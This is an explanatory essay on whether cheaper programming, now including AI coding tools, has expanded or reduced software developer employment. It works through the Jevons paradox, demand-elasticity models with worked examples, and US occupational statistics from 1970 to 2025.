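# Did cheaper programming create or destroy programming jobs? The evidence from the PC, internet and mobile eras

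## What it means for software demand to expand or run out

A developer here means anyone paid mainly to design, write or maintain computer programs. Since the 1950s, high-level languages, ready-made components, automated testing and lately AI assistants have each reduced the labour needed to produce a given program, yet the number of developers has grown. People who study the industry disagree about why. One explanation is that cheaper programming caused the growth, because customers ordered far more software once it cost less. Another is that the growth came from new machines and networks (the personal computer, the internet, the smartphone) that would have needed a great deal of software whatever it cost to write. Which explanation is right matters most when programming gets cheaper and no new machine or network comes along.

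Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, estimates that American output of software per developer rose 150 percent between 2003 and 2025. If Americans had wanted only as much software in 2025 as in 2003, two fifths as many developers could have produced it. Instead the number of developers grew, to a record 2.5 million by Bessen's count in February 2026, so total output must have risen faster than output per developer. Both output figures depend on a price index, which is used to convert spending on software into an estimate of quantity. An error in the index would distort both figures equally but would not affect the number of developers.

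### Jevons on coal

The idea that saving a resource can increase its use is much older than computing. Britain depended on coal in the 1860s, and people who feared it would run out hoped that better engines would make it last by doing the same work with less fuel. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons called this "a confusion of ideas". He argued that Britain burned so much coal because its engines and furnaces were economical.

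The argument starts from the fact that an industry's coal use equals the number of works times the average amount each burns. If ironmasters learn to smelt with less coal, their profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and buyers want more iron. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improved ones save. Jevons reported that in Scotland, coal use per ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds and total coal use then rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. The steam engine had a similar history. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it: "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." Later engineers raised the work done per bushel of coal at least tenfold in under a century, and owners used the cheaper power to drain mines, supply towns with water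 and drive factories.

Jevons thought the effect had exceptions. He expected most of the coal saved in household fires to stay saved, and he allowed that a saving might not raise consumption in one trade but might raise it in others. His evidence is also weaker than he believed. Efficiency and consumption rose together in his cases, but they come from a country that was industrialising fast, and some of the new demand for iron and steam might have come without the gains in efficiency.

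Energy economists now measure the response on a scale. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines the rebound effect as

R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving),

where the potential saving is what efficiency would achieve if people went on using the same amount of heat, light or transport. Between 0 and 100 percent the rebound is partial: people use somewhat more, and some of the saving survives. Above 100 percent total use of the resource goes up. That is the Jevons effect, which energy economists also call backfire.

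The same reasoning applies to labour in a software department. If ten developers deliver 100 features a year and a new tool doubles each developer's output, the potential saving is five developers.

| Features ordered per year with the new tool | Developers needed | Developers saved | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 140 | 7 | 3 | 40% |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 300 | 15 | −5 | 200% |

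Customers get more software in every row except the top one, but the department needs more developers than it had before only in the 300-feature row.

Economists still dispute how large rebounds are in practice, even for energy. *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox*, a 2025 Planet Money article from the American broadcaster NPR, reports that most economists who study modern energy markets closely find small ones. For example, someone who buys an efficient car drives a little more but still burns less fuel. Stern's survey also finds that the direct rebound is modest. When effects on the whole economy are included, however, the estimates it covers range from savings larger than the potential to backfire, where total energy use rises. Some recent models put the rebound close to 100 percent, which means nearly all the potential savings are lost. Because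 the general principle is consistent with such different outcomes, it cannot be used to estimate the size of the rebound for software.

### From coal to labour

Jevons extended his argument from coal to labour in the same chapter. He wrote that new machinery throws people out of work "for the moment", but the cheaper products then sell so well that employment widens, and he gave the example of seamstresses with sewing machines. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has revived the idea as the "Jevons employment effect". Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, describes Slok's version, in which labour takes the place of coal and cheaper professional work enlarges the market for it. The writer Cal Newport applies the question to software. If one developer can now do the work of five, companies might dismiss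 80 percent of their developers, or software might become so cheap that many more people pay to have their own. Demand for software would have to grow fivefold to keep the same number of developers employed.

That requires several things, and the first on Planet Money's list is that workers actually become more productive. The savings must then reach buyers as lower prices or better quality; economists call the share that does so the pass-through. Buyers must also respond strongly. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Planet Money quotes, contrasts pilots with farmers. Jets made pilots far more productive, and people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots. Tractors and other machines also made farmers far more productive, but people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, and farming's share of American workers fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to under 2 percent.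 The pilot example is weaker evidence about prices because jets also made flying faster, so some of the new passengers may have been paying for speed rather than responding to fares.

A coal-fired engine cannot run without coal, but someone may find a way to produce software without a developer. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for job growth, which the next section derives formally. Buyers must respond strongly to price, and technology must not easily replace the worker. Claims about rising demand also depend on which resource the speaker means. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" in January 2025, he was referring to the use of AI, which could soar without any more developers finding work.

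### Price elasticity, saturation and demand shifts

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to price. It is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a 10 percent cut in the price of custom booking systems brings 20 percent more orders, the elasticity is about 2 and demand is elastic; if it brings 5 percent more, the elasticity is about 0.5 and demand is inelastic. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, describe the Jevons effect as a long-run elasticity above 1. They distinguish existing users who buy more from new users and new uses, which they note can take many years to appear. Electricity, for example, lit homes and streets long before most of its present uses existed. An elasticity measured soon after a price cut may therefore be lower than the long-run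 elasticity.

Demand is saturated when further price cuts increase it so little that productivity gains reduce employment. A company whose payroll program already does everything it needs will not order a second one just because the price has halved. Angelo raises this doubt about Slok's forecast for professional work, arguing that cheaper legal memos create jobs only if there was a large unmet demand for them, and that much of the demand may already have been met.

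Expanding and running out both describe how buyers respond when the price of software changes. A demand shift is a change in how much software people want at a given price, caused by something else, such as a new device or network. A shop that orders a website because the cost has dropped from $20,000 to $5,000 is responding to price, while a shop that orders a phone app because its customers now carry smartphones is part of a demand shift and might have paid the old price. Both orders give developers work, and sales figures don't show why the shops bought. Crediting cheaper tools with the jobs therefore requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what employment would have been without those tools. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since plentiful cheap apps help make a phone worth buying.

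### Three meanings of "more software"

Much of the disagreement about jobs arises because "more software" can mean more copies and more use, more products and features, or more development work. Sending an existing program to another million people costs its maker almost nothing and may need no new developers. Adding a product or feature does take development work, but how much depends on the tools. Only development work, the hours spent designing, writing, testing and repairing programs, employs developers directly. In the table above, the department that goes from 100 features to 140 does so with three fewer developers.

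Sales-based measures of output blur these meanings because they count extra subscriptions to an unchanged program as more output, even though no new development took place. Software production and use can also diverge. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked at four large app marketplaces after AI coding tools spread and found moderately more new apps but no rise in total usage. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but only part of the gains carried through to software output or employment. With AI agents, the extra code piled up at the review stage.

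Software products can also create more work. In *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, the software entrepreneur Jim Rutt notes that a company with a new customer database soon wants reports, mobile screens, backups and compliance logs. Copies are nearly free, Rutt observes, but fitting a program to one customer's way of working is expensive, and he expects lower costs to create new demand for that fitting. Developers may not get the resulting work, since a customer with good enough tools could do it alone.

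### Four positions on software demand

The most confident view is that demand always expands. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Laurie Voss, who writes as Seldo (2026), calls demand "for practical purposes infinite", at least over the next ten years, and points to dentists and schools with bad websites and small businesses that still run on a spreadsheet and a group chat. Others lean the same way with less certainty. In *Jevons paradox*, Willison (2024) raised the possibility that cheaper code would massively increase demand for custom software and so for engineers. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) are cautiously optimistic because deciding what to build and delivering it are hard to automate.

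Bessen argues that demand for software has expanded for decades but can run out. In textiles, cheaper cloth created jobs for more than a century, but by the mid-twentieth century people had most of the clothes they wanted, and lower prices no longer sold much more. Bessen does not expect this to happen to software soon. Rutt also leans towards expansion but is less sure, because a small manufacturer may have nobody to specify and maintain a custom program, however cheap the code.

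Stephan Schmidt, a coach to chief technology officers, expects more software and fewer developers. In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong* (2026), he accepts that cheaper code will lead to far more programs, but argues that many companies lack ideas rather than developers, that AI raises each developer's output faster than demand grows, and that restaurant owners and teachers will build their own tools. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, invoked the Jevons paradox at an event, but then warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause unusual disruption (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

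The last position is that the historical record cannot settle the question. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that rising productivity does not determine whether total software demand will grow, which it treats as an empirical question. Energy research suggests that this will be hard to answer from history. Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, called the paradox "extremely difficult to test empirically" more than 140 years after Jevons proposed it, and Stern cautions that historical comparisons of energy use cannot identify causes. Employment data present the same difficulty. Raymond and Dillon (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that producing more software raises the demand for labour while higher productivity lowers the labour needed for each unit, and employment figures show only the net result.

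## When cheaper production raises employment: the economic theory

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, worked out the exact condition under which the extra sales from a lower price outweigh the labour that a better tool saves. He wanted to explain why American cotton mills, steelworks and car plants added production workers for decades while machines cut the labour needed for each yard of cloth and ton of steel, and then shed workers for decades. Faster automation cannot explain the reversal, because labour productivity in cotton and steel grew at similar rates in both periods.

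### The elasticity condition

Suppose an industry employs L workers who each produce A units, so that its output is A × L. Bessen assumes that new technology raises A, which means that it makes each worker's time go further without removing the worker. Bessen also assumes that sellers compete until the price of a unit, p, equals the cost of the labour in it:

p = w / A,

where w is the wage. A worker who earns $200 a day and makes four units adds $50 to the cost of each. If a machine lets the same worker make eight, the figure falls to $25. Buyers purchase a quantity D(p) that depends on the price, and the industry produces what they buy. So A × L = D(p), or

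L = D(p) / A.

Higher productivity (A) reduces the number of workers needed for a given quantity, but it also lowers the price, which increases the quantity sold. When productivity rises by 1 percent, the price falls by about 1 percent and sales rise by about ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each unit takes about 1 percent less labour, so employment changes by about ε − 1 percent. Employment grows if ε is above 1, shrinks if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1, however much productivity rises.

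Multiplying both sides of the equation for L by the wage gives w × L = p × D(p), which means the industry's wage bill equals what its customers spend. At a given wage, better tools add jobs only if they lead customers to spend more in total. This form of the equation is useful for software because statisticians can add up spending in current dollars without a price index.

In a later summary of the work, Bessen concludes that the elasticity of demand determines whether jobs grow or shrink, while productivity growth affects only how fast. If demand is elastic, tools that improve faster lead to faster hiring.

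### An example: productivity up 50 percent

Suppose a new tool lets each developer produce 50 percent more. The labour cost of a unit falls by a third, because 1 ÷ 1.5 is two thirds. If buyers receive the whole saving and their elasticity is 2, they buy 1.5² = 2.25 times as much. Producing that much takes 2.25 ÷ 1.5 = 1.5 times as many developers, so headcount rises 50 percent. If their elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 1.22 times as much, and headcount falls 18 percent.

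But developers' pay is seldom the whole cost of a software product. Companies also pay for sales, customer support, servers and management. Suppose developers account for 30 percent of the cost and the other costs per unit stay fixed. The tool then reduces the cost of a unit from 100 to 70 + 30 ÷ 1.5 = 90. The price falls 10 percent instead of 33 percent, so buyers with an elasticity of 2 buy 23 percent more. Since each developer now produces 50 percent more, headcount falls 18 percent. Headcount would stay level if the elasticity were about 3.85.

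Incomplete pass-through has a similar effect. If developers are the only cost but sellers keep half the saving as profit, the price falls by a sixth instead of a third, and developer employment falls slightly even with an elasticity of 2.

| Developers' share of cost | Share of saving passed on | Price after the tool (before = 100) | Headcount if elasticity is 0.5 (before = 100) | Headcount if elasticity is 2 (before = 100) | Break-even elasticity |
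|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All | 67 | 82 | 150 | 1 |
| 100% | Half | 83 | 73 | 96 | 2.2 |
| 30% | All | 90 | 70 | 82 | 3.85 |

For a very small gain in productivity, the break-even elasticity is 1 divided by the developers' share of the cost, or about 3.3 when the share is 30 percent. It is higher for a 50 percent gain because the tool reduces that share, in the example from 30 percent to 22 percent (20 out of 90). Another gain of the same size would then reduce total cost by less, so buyers would have to respond even more strongly to keep the same number of developers employed.

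The calculation assumes that other costs stay fixed, which probably makes the break-even elasticity too high in some cases. The same technology may also make support and administration cheaper, which would lower the price further. Companies may also use cheap programming to automate tasks that clerks used to do, or to replace something else, and this would lower the break-even elasticity too. Still, the calculation shows why an elasticity just above 1, the figure people usually quote for the Jevons effect, is enough to raise employment only when developers are nearly the whole cost and buyers receive nearly all the saving.

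### Why employment rises and later falls

Bessen offers a reason why demand for a product can be elastic at one time and inelastic at another, which the condition does not explain. He starts from an observation that the French engineer Jules Dupuit made in 1844. When stone is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most. When it gets cheaper, they also use it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Cloth has a similar range of uses. Bessen notes that in the early nineteenth century the average adult had a single set of clothing, and people made much of their cloth at home. As factory cloth became cheaper, they bought more clothes, and eventually curtains and upholstery.

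To put this formally, rank every possible use of a product by its value to the buyer. Let f(v) be the quantity that uses of value v require, and let F(p) be the quantity required by all uses worth less than p. Choose units so that all the uses together require a quantity of 1. The buyer purchases for every use worth more than the price, so

D(p) = 1 − F(p) and ε(p) = p × f(p) / (1 − F(p)).

The denominator is the quantity that people already buy at price p, and f(p) measures the uses that a small price cut would add. When the price is high, people buy little, so a few new uses increase demand by a large proportion. Once the price is low, people have already covered most of the uses, and another cut adds almost nothing.

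Suppose a company would like 100 programs, with values spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. A developer costs $100,000 a year, and a program costs whatever the developer is paid while writing it.

| Programs per developer per year | Price of a program | Programs ordered | Total spending | Developers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $90,000 | 10 | $900,000 | 9 |
| 2 | $50,000 | 50 | $2,500,000 | 25 |
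| 4 | $25,000 | 75 | $1,875,000 | 19 |
| 10 | $10,000 | 90 | $900,000 | 9 |

Orders rise in every row, but employment peaks when a program costs $50,000, the price at which the elasticity is 1. Economists call this rise and fall in employment an inverted U. Companies at the top and bottom of the table employ the same number of developers, but the next improvement in tools would lead the one at the top to hire and the one at the bottom to lay people off.

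Bessen proves that the elasticity falls from above 1 to below 1 in this way if the values follow a uniform distribution (as in the example), or a normal, lognormal or exponential one. But if they follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few uses are worth vastly more than the rest, the elasticity is the same at every price above the lowest value. Employment then keeps moving in one direction until the price is low enough to make every use worthwhile. Whether the uses of software have such a long tail is an empirical question.

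In the model, faster progress does not always mean faster hiring, because it lowers prices and so brings the peak in employment closer. Bessen accepted this and limited the analysis to the following 10 or 20 years, partly because rapid price cuts might saturate markets that were then still elastic. The model also assumes that buyers respond to lower prices at once. If they need years to think of new uses, very fast improvement could reduce employment for a time, even where the long-run elasticity is well above 1.

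### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen fitted the model to American consumption per person of cotton cloth, steel and cars, assuming that the values of their uses follow a lognormal distribution. The estimated price elasticities at the beginning and end of each series were:

| Industry | First year | Elasticity | Last year | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 1810 | 2.13 | 1995 | 0.02 |
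| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | 1982 | 0.16 |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | 2007 | 0.15 |

In 1810, a 1 percent gain in productivity in cotton would have raised employment by about 1.1 percent. In 1995, it would have reduced employment by almost 1 percent, because lower prices would hardly have increased cloth sales. Over the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold and consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Later, the number of production workers in mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011.

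The curves account for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption in each industry. Bessen then added population, imports, productivity and working hours to estimate employment, and his estimates tracked its actual rise and fall. The main errors have clear causes, including the Great Depression, wartime work in car plants, and import competition in steel after 1982 and textiles after 1995.

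Other economists have explained the decline of manufacturing by rising incomes, since families spend a smaller share of their money on necessities as they get richer. Bessen's *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* argues in reply that prices changed far more than incomes did. Between 1810 and 2011, real American income per person rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and the real price of cloth fell to roughly a thousandth of its former level. Each market also began to grow with a specific invention: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer process for making steel in 1856 and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913.

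These are good reasons to take prices seriously, but the fits are weaker evidence than they look. The lognormal assumption guarantees that the elasticity falls with the price and eventually crosses 1, so the data could determine only when it crossed. The main explanatory variable, labour productivity, rose fairly steadily for the whole period, and so did many other things that might have increased demand. The early car estimate is the most doubtful. Between 1910 and the 1920s, cars became more reliable and governments paved more roads, which also raised sales, so a curve that relates sales to productivity will overstate the effect of lower prices.

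*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) separately tests the effect of computers. The model suggests that they should do less harm to employment outside manufacturing, where Bessen expects demand to be less saturated. In data for 1984 to 2007, industries that used more computers lost jobs if they were in manufacturing and gained a few if they were not. This agrees with the model, although the test does not measure the elasticity of demand.

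### A product that keeps changing

Bessen notes that the model leaves out the business cycle, close substitutes, new products that add uses, and trade that affects the industries buying cloth or steel. The omission of new products matters most for software. The model assumes a fixed set of uses, more of which become worth paying for as the price falls. Cloth had much the same uses in 1995 as in 1810, but software in 2025 included smartphone apps and video streaming services, which nobody could have bought in 1985 at any price.

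It is simple to extend the formula. If new uses increase demand by g percent a year at unchanged prices, and productivity grows by a percent a year, employment grows by roughly

g + (ε − 1) × a percent a year.

An industry with inelastic demand can therefore keep adding jobs as long as new uses arrive fast enough. With an elasticity of 0.5 and productivity growing 4 percent a year, new uses must add 2 percent a year to demand to hold employment steady. On this view, demand for each kind of program may saturate as demand for cloth did, but the industry keeps growing because developers, or the makers of new devices, keep adding new kinds. Bessen argued something similar in the 2026 report on software jobs, attributing the growth partly to new and improved products and saying that it could end if people no longer wanted them. In textiles, new uses such as curtains and upholstery only postponed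 the peak in employment.

The extended formula also shows why growth rates alone cannot establish which explanation of past hiring is right. By Bessen's figures, American software output grew about 9 percent a year and output per developer about 4 percent. If prices fell as fast as productivity rose, an elasticity of 2.25 with no new uses would produce those growth rates, but so would an elasticity of 0.5 with new uses adding 7 percent a year. In the first case, cheaper programming created the jobs, and a further jump in productivity would create more. In the second, cheaper programming reduced employment while new uses more than made up the losses, so a jump in productivity without new uses would cause heavy job losses.

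Bessen notes in his longer paper that the model holds only if the product has no close substitute or the substitute's price barely changes. An AI assistant that answers a manager's question directly might be a close substitute for a small reporting program. If the assistant's price falls faster than the program's, demand for the program could shrink even as the program gets cheaper.

### Costly to write, almost free to copy

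In Bessen's model, every extra yard of cloth needs more labour. Custom software is similar because each order takes developers' time, but extra copies of packaged software take almost no labour. Employment in packaged software therefore depends on how many different programs companies find worth writing, and the number of copies sold affects employment only through the revenue it brings.

The standard model of such markets comes from Dixit and Stiglitz (1977), *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, a general paper on product variety that doesn't discuss software or jobs. Each product has a one-time fixed cost and a constant cost per copy. For software, the fixed cost is mainly development, and the cost per copy covers things like hosting and support. Buyers value variety and treat the products as similar but not identical. Each seller charges a markup over the cost per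 copy that depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between products. After covering the cost of the copies, the seller has a fraction 1/σ of revenue left to pay for development.

New sellers keep entering as long as that remainder covers the cost of writing another product, and they stop when the last one only just breaks even. At that point

number of products × cost of writing one = total spending ÷ σ.

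The right-hand side does not depend on the cost of writing a program. So if buyers spend the same total amount, cheaper development leads to more products but the same total spending on development. If all of that spending goes to developers' pay, and pay per developer does not change, the number of developers stays the same.

For example, suppose customers spend $120 million a year on accounting programs and σ is 3, so a third of revenue, $40 million, is available for development. If writing and maintaining one program costs $4 million a year in developers' pay, the market supports ten programs. If a tool halves this cost, new companies enter until there are twenty programs. Each program then earns $6 million a year instead of $12 million, and developers still receive $40 million in all. In Bessen's terms, this is the same outcome as an elasticity of exactly 1.

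The number of developers changes when total spending on software changes. Dixit and Stiglitz show that this spending depends on how easily buyers can switch between a whole group of products and everything else they might buy. More variety makes the group better value even if no single price changes. If the elasticity of substitution between the group and the rest of the economy is above 1, buyers spend more on the group and spending on development rises, but if it is below 1, they need less money to satisfy their wants and spending on development falls. Bessen's condition has the same threshold of 1, but here it applies to software as a category, so knowing that customers readily switch between two accounting programs does not tell us whether total spending will rise.

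*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, January 2026) applies free entry to open-source software, which anyone may use without paying. Developers earn a reward for each user through reputation, consulting or paid add-ons. A developer pays to write a program before finding out how good it is, then releases it only if it will attract enough users to cover the cost of documenting and maintaining it. In equilibrium, the total cost of writing programs depends on the reward per user and how widely quality varies, not on the tools. When only developers use AI, they write more programs but release the same number, because more programs compete for the same users and weaker ones no longer justify the cost of release. The released programs are better on average.

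The same paper describes how total rewards can fall while use rises. If people let an AI agent choose and install programs, they stop visiting the websites where maintainers find paying customers. For example, the creator of Tailwind, a popular toolkit for designing web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue close to 80 percent, although more people were using it than ever. In the model, a fall in the reward per user causes a proportionally larger fall in the number of programs, because new programs are partly built from existing ones.

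Free entry is the most questionable assumption. A company whose customers cannot easily leave can keep the savings from cheaper development without facing new rivals, and it may then need fewer developers for the same product. Entrants can also struggle to find users even when programs are easy to write. Koren and colleagues count about 125 million repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub, of which only about 10 million have ever received a star, the site's mark of approval.

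### Jobs made of linked tasks

All these models treat a developer's output as a single quantity. In practice a developer decides what to build, writes code, tests it and releases it, and a tool may speed up only one of these tasks. Studies of AI often estimate the effect on a job from the share of its tasks that AI can do, which assumes that automating one task does not affect the value of the others.

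*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. Its model builds on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The quality of the final product is the quality of every task multiplied together, so one bad task ruins the whole. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the rest.

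Suppose a job has four tasks and a machine takes over one, doing it as well as the worker did. The worker can now spend a third more time on each of the other three, and output rises to (4/3)³ = 2.37 times its old level. Even a machine only 42 percent as good as the worker would leave output unchanged, because the worker does the other tasks better. If machines as good as the worker take over two or three tasks, output reaches four times the original. If they take over all four, output returns to its original level because the worker has no task left on which to use the freed time. Automation therefore makes the worker more valuable as long as at least one task is left for them to do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, adding up the tasks exposed to automation overstates the number of workers who will lose their jobs.

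As Imas and Shukla (2026) point out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the number of workers an industry needs still depends on how much more customers buy at the lower price. The multiplied gains from linked tasks raise output per worker by more than the time saved would suggest, which makes the resulting rise or fall in employment larger.

Links between tasks can also limit productivity gains. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the AI tools available by 2026, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, together increased developers' code changes by 180 percent, but projects by only 50 percent and releases to users by 30 percent. They attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. The productivity gain in the elasticity condition should therefore be nearer 30 percent than 180, because customers buy released software. A smaller gain eliminates fewer jobs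 if demand is inelastic and creates fewer if it is elastic.

Links between tasks also affect how workers divide their time within a job. *The Directions of Technical Change*, a 2026 paper, shows that something like the Jevons effect can occur inside a single job, with a worker who gets better at a task spending more time on it, but only if the tasks are substitutes. If each task must reach a certain level, as when code needs a design and a test, the worker spends less time on the one that has become easier. So a developer with a good coding tool may write far more code in fewer hours.

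There is some evidence that an occupation's employment depends on how automation is spread across its tasks, as well as on the average level. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to identify which AI applications each firm had adopted and which tasks they resembled. An occupation whose tasks were one standard deviation more exposed on average lost about 14 percent of its share of the firm's employment. An occupation whose exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in some of its tasks gained about 8 percent. The firms also grew as they became more productive, which offset much of the loss. The data mostly predate generative AI, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current coding tools.

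The number of tasks in a job also affects how much a firm gains by automating one of them. Imas and Shukla consider a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves little if the worker has 19 other tasks, because it still needs the worker, but it saves the whole wage if that task is the only one left. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks, and Imas and Shukla worry more about truck drivers than about management consultants, even though AI can help with more of what consultants do. A junior developer who mostly turns written specifications into code has a narrower job than a senior developer. Raymond and Dillon find a matching pattern in hiring, which fell for junior roles heavy in coding and held up for jobs that combine coding with design.

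### When no human task remains

In the models so far, a tool lets a developer produce more per hour. A company can also buy AI to replace some of those hours. The effect on employment then depends on how easily AI replaces labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a company raises its use of AI relative to labour when AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. Suppose AI accounts for a share s of the cost of a program and the price of AI falls by 1 percent. The price of the program then falls by s percent, and sales rise by ε × s percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. The company also replaces some labour with AI, so the labour in each program falls by s times the elasticity of substitution, in percent. Employment rises only if ε is greater than the elasticity of substitution.

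This formalizes the two requirements in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, elastic demand and a worker who is hard to replace. That paper uses 0.5 as an example of a low elasticity of substitution and 5 as an example of a high one. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a demand elasticity of 0.6 would be enough for jobs to grow. If it is 5, the demand elasticity would have to be above 5, and only one of Bessen's six estimates, for cars in 1910, is that large.

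Bessen points out that once machines replace people completely, the elasticity of demand no longer matters for employment, because extra sales require no workers. Strong demand would therefore not protect jobs if AI could do every task. Complete replacement has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen finds only one, elevator operator, that disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Many others vanished because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a different technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators. But this record covers machines that each did a narrow range of things, so it is a weak guide to the effects of AI systems that can already write, test and review code.

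The models of software also assume that people are needed. Koren and colleagues treat people as essential to development and cite 2025 survey evidence that experienced developers kept control of design when they used AI agents. Bessen expected in March 2026 that people would be needed for the near future to design products and check that the software does what the design requires. Both are judgements about the tools of the time, and a model that assumes them cannot be used to predict how long they will remain true.

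*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models what happens to pay as the tasks that need people run out. Near full automation, total labour income is proportional to the size of the remaining set of human tasks multiplied by a measure of the surrounding economy's productivity. Labour income can hold up for a time while the set shrinks, if productivity grows faster. Once the set shrinks faster than productivity grows, labour income falls towards zero, even if output is still rising.

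## Official statistics on software jobs, output and prices

Testing the elasticity condition against history requires the number of developers, the quantity of software they produced, and its price. US government agencies publish all three, but only the first comes close to a direct count. Statisticians calculate the quantity of software by dividing spending on it by a price index. That index is based partly on developers' wages, because companies write much of their software for their own use, and software that is never sold has no sale price.

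### Computer occupations since 1970

Official counts of computer workers begin with the 1970 census, the first for which the Census Bureau had categories for computer work. Earlier censuses counted programmers under other occupations, so there are no comparable figures for the 1950s and 1960s. *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen 2016) tracks computer occupations from 1970 to 2014. The bureau had three categories in 1970 and twelve by 2010, so Beckhusen converted the older counts to the 2010 categories using estimates of how much of each old category belongs in each new one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* lists the same occupations, and adding them up extends the series to 2025.

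| Year | People in computer occupations | Share of the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | 2.5% |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% |
| 2025 | 6.8 million | 4.0% |

The 2025 figure comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, whereas Beckhusen used censuses and the much larger American Community Survey. The last increase in the table is therefore less certain than the others. Even so, the group grew about fifteenfold in 55 years, or about 5 percent a year, and its share of the labour force rose more than sixfold.

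Most of these people are not developers. In 2014 software developers were 25 percent of the group, computer programmers 10 percent and web developers 4 percent. The rest included help-desk staff, network administrators, systems analysts and managers. The long series therefore measures the growth of computer work in general, and counting the people who write software requires the figures for individual occupations.

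Beckhusen also compares the pay of people who worked full time all year in computer jobs below management. In 2014 dollars, men's median earnings rose 9 percent, from $74,180 in 1970 to $80,895 in 2014. Women's rose 23 percent, from $57,315 to $70,385. Men in computer jobs earned a third more than men in general in 1970 and nearly two-thirds more in 2014, but much of that increase came from a fall in other men's pay. Employers hired ten times as many people while real pay rose fairly slowly. The slow rise matters because, in theory, better tools lower the price of software only if wages do not absorb the gain.

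### Computer programmers and software developers

Federal definitions treat computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations, though most people would not. A computer programmer writes and tests code using specifications from a software developer or someone else. A software developer studies what users need and designs the software. Bessen notes that the title of computer programmer "has been declining for decades", and headlines about vanishing programming jobs often rely on that category alone.

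The decline began later than the phrase suggests. The household survey's figures for 1984 to 2004 come from *Employed persons 16 years and older, by detailed occupation*, a table in a 2006 report on women and minorities in science and engineering. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* gives the figures for 2003, and its *Employed people by detailed occupation and age* gives those for 2025. All figures are in thousands.

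| Year | Computer programmers | Systems analysts and computer scientists | Software engineers or developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 507 | 310 | no category |
| 1990 | 600 | 609 | no category |
| 1996 | 561 | 1,093 | no category |
| 2000 | 699 | 1,797 | no category |
| 2002 | 605 | 1,742 | no category |
| 2003 | 563 | 722 | 758 |
| 2004 | 564 | 700 | 813 |
| 2025 | 381 | 598 | 2,254 |

The number of programmers rose from 1984 to 2000 and has since fallen by 45 percent. Until 2002, the fast-growing job title was systems analyst, whose numbers rose almost sixfold in sixteen years. The survey then adopted a new classification with a separate category for software engineers, later renamed software developers. Between 2002 and 2003, the published number of systems analysts fell by a million and 758,000 people were counted as software engineers, though hardly any of these people had changed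 jobs.

*Employed full time*, a recoded series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, extends the new category back to 2000. It shows 707,000 full-time software engineers in that year, when the original tables had none. Joining the old programmer category to the new developer category in a chart without this correction would make it look as if a new occupation had suddenly appeared.

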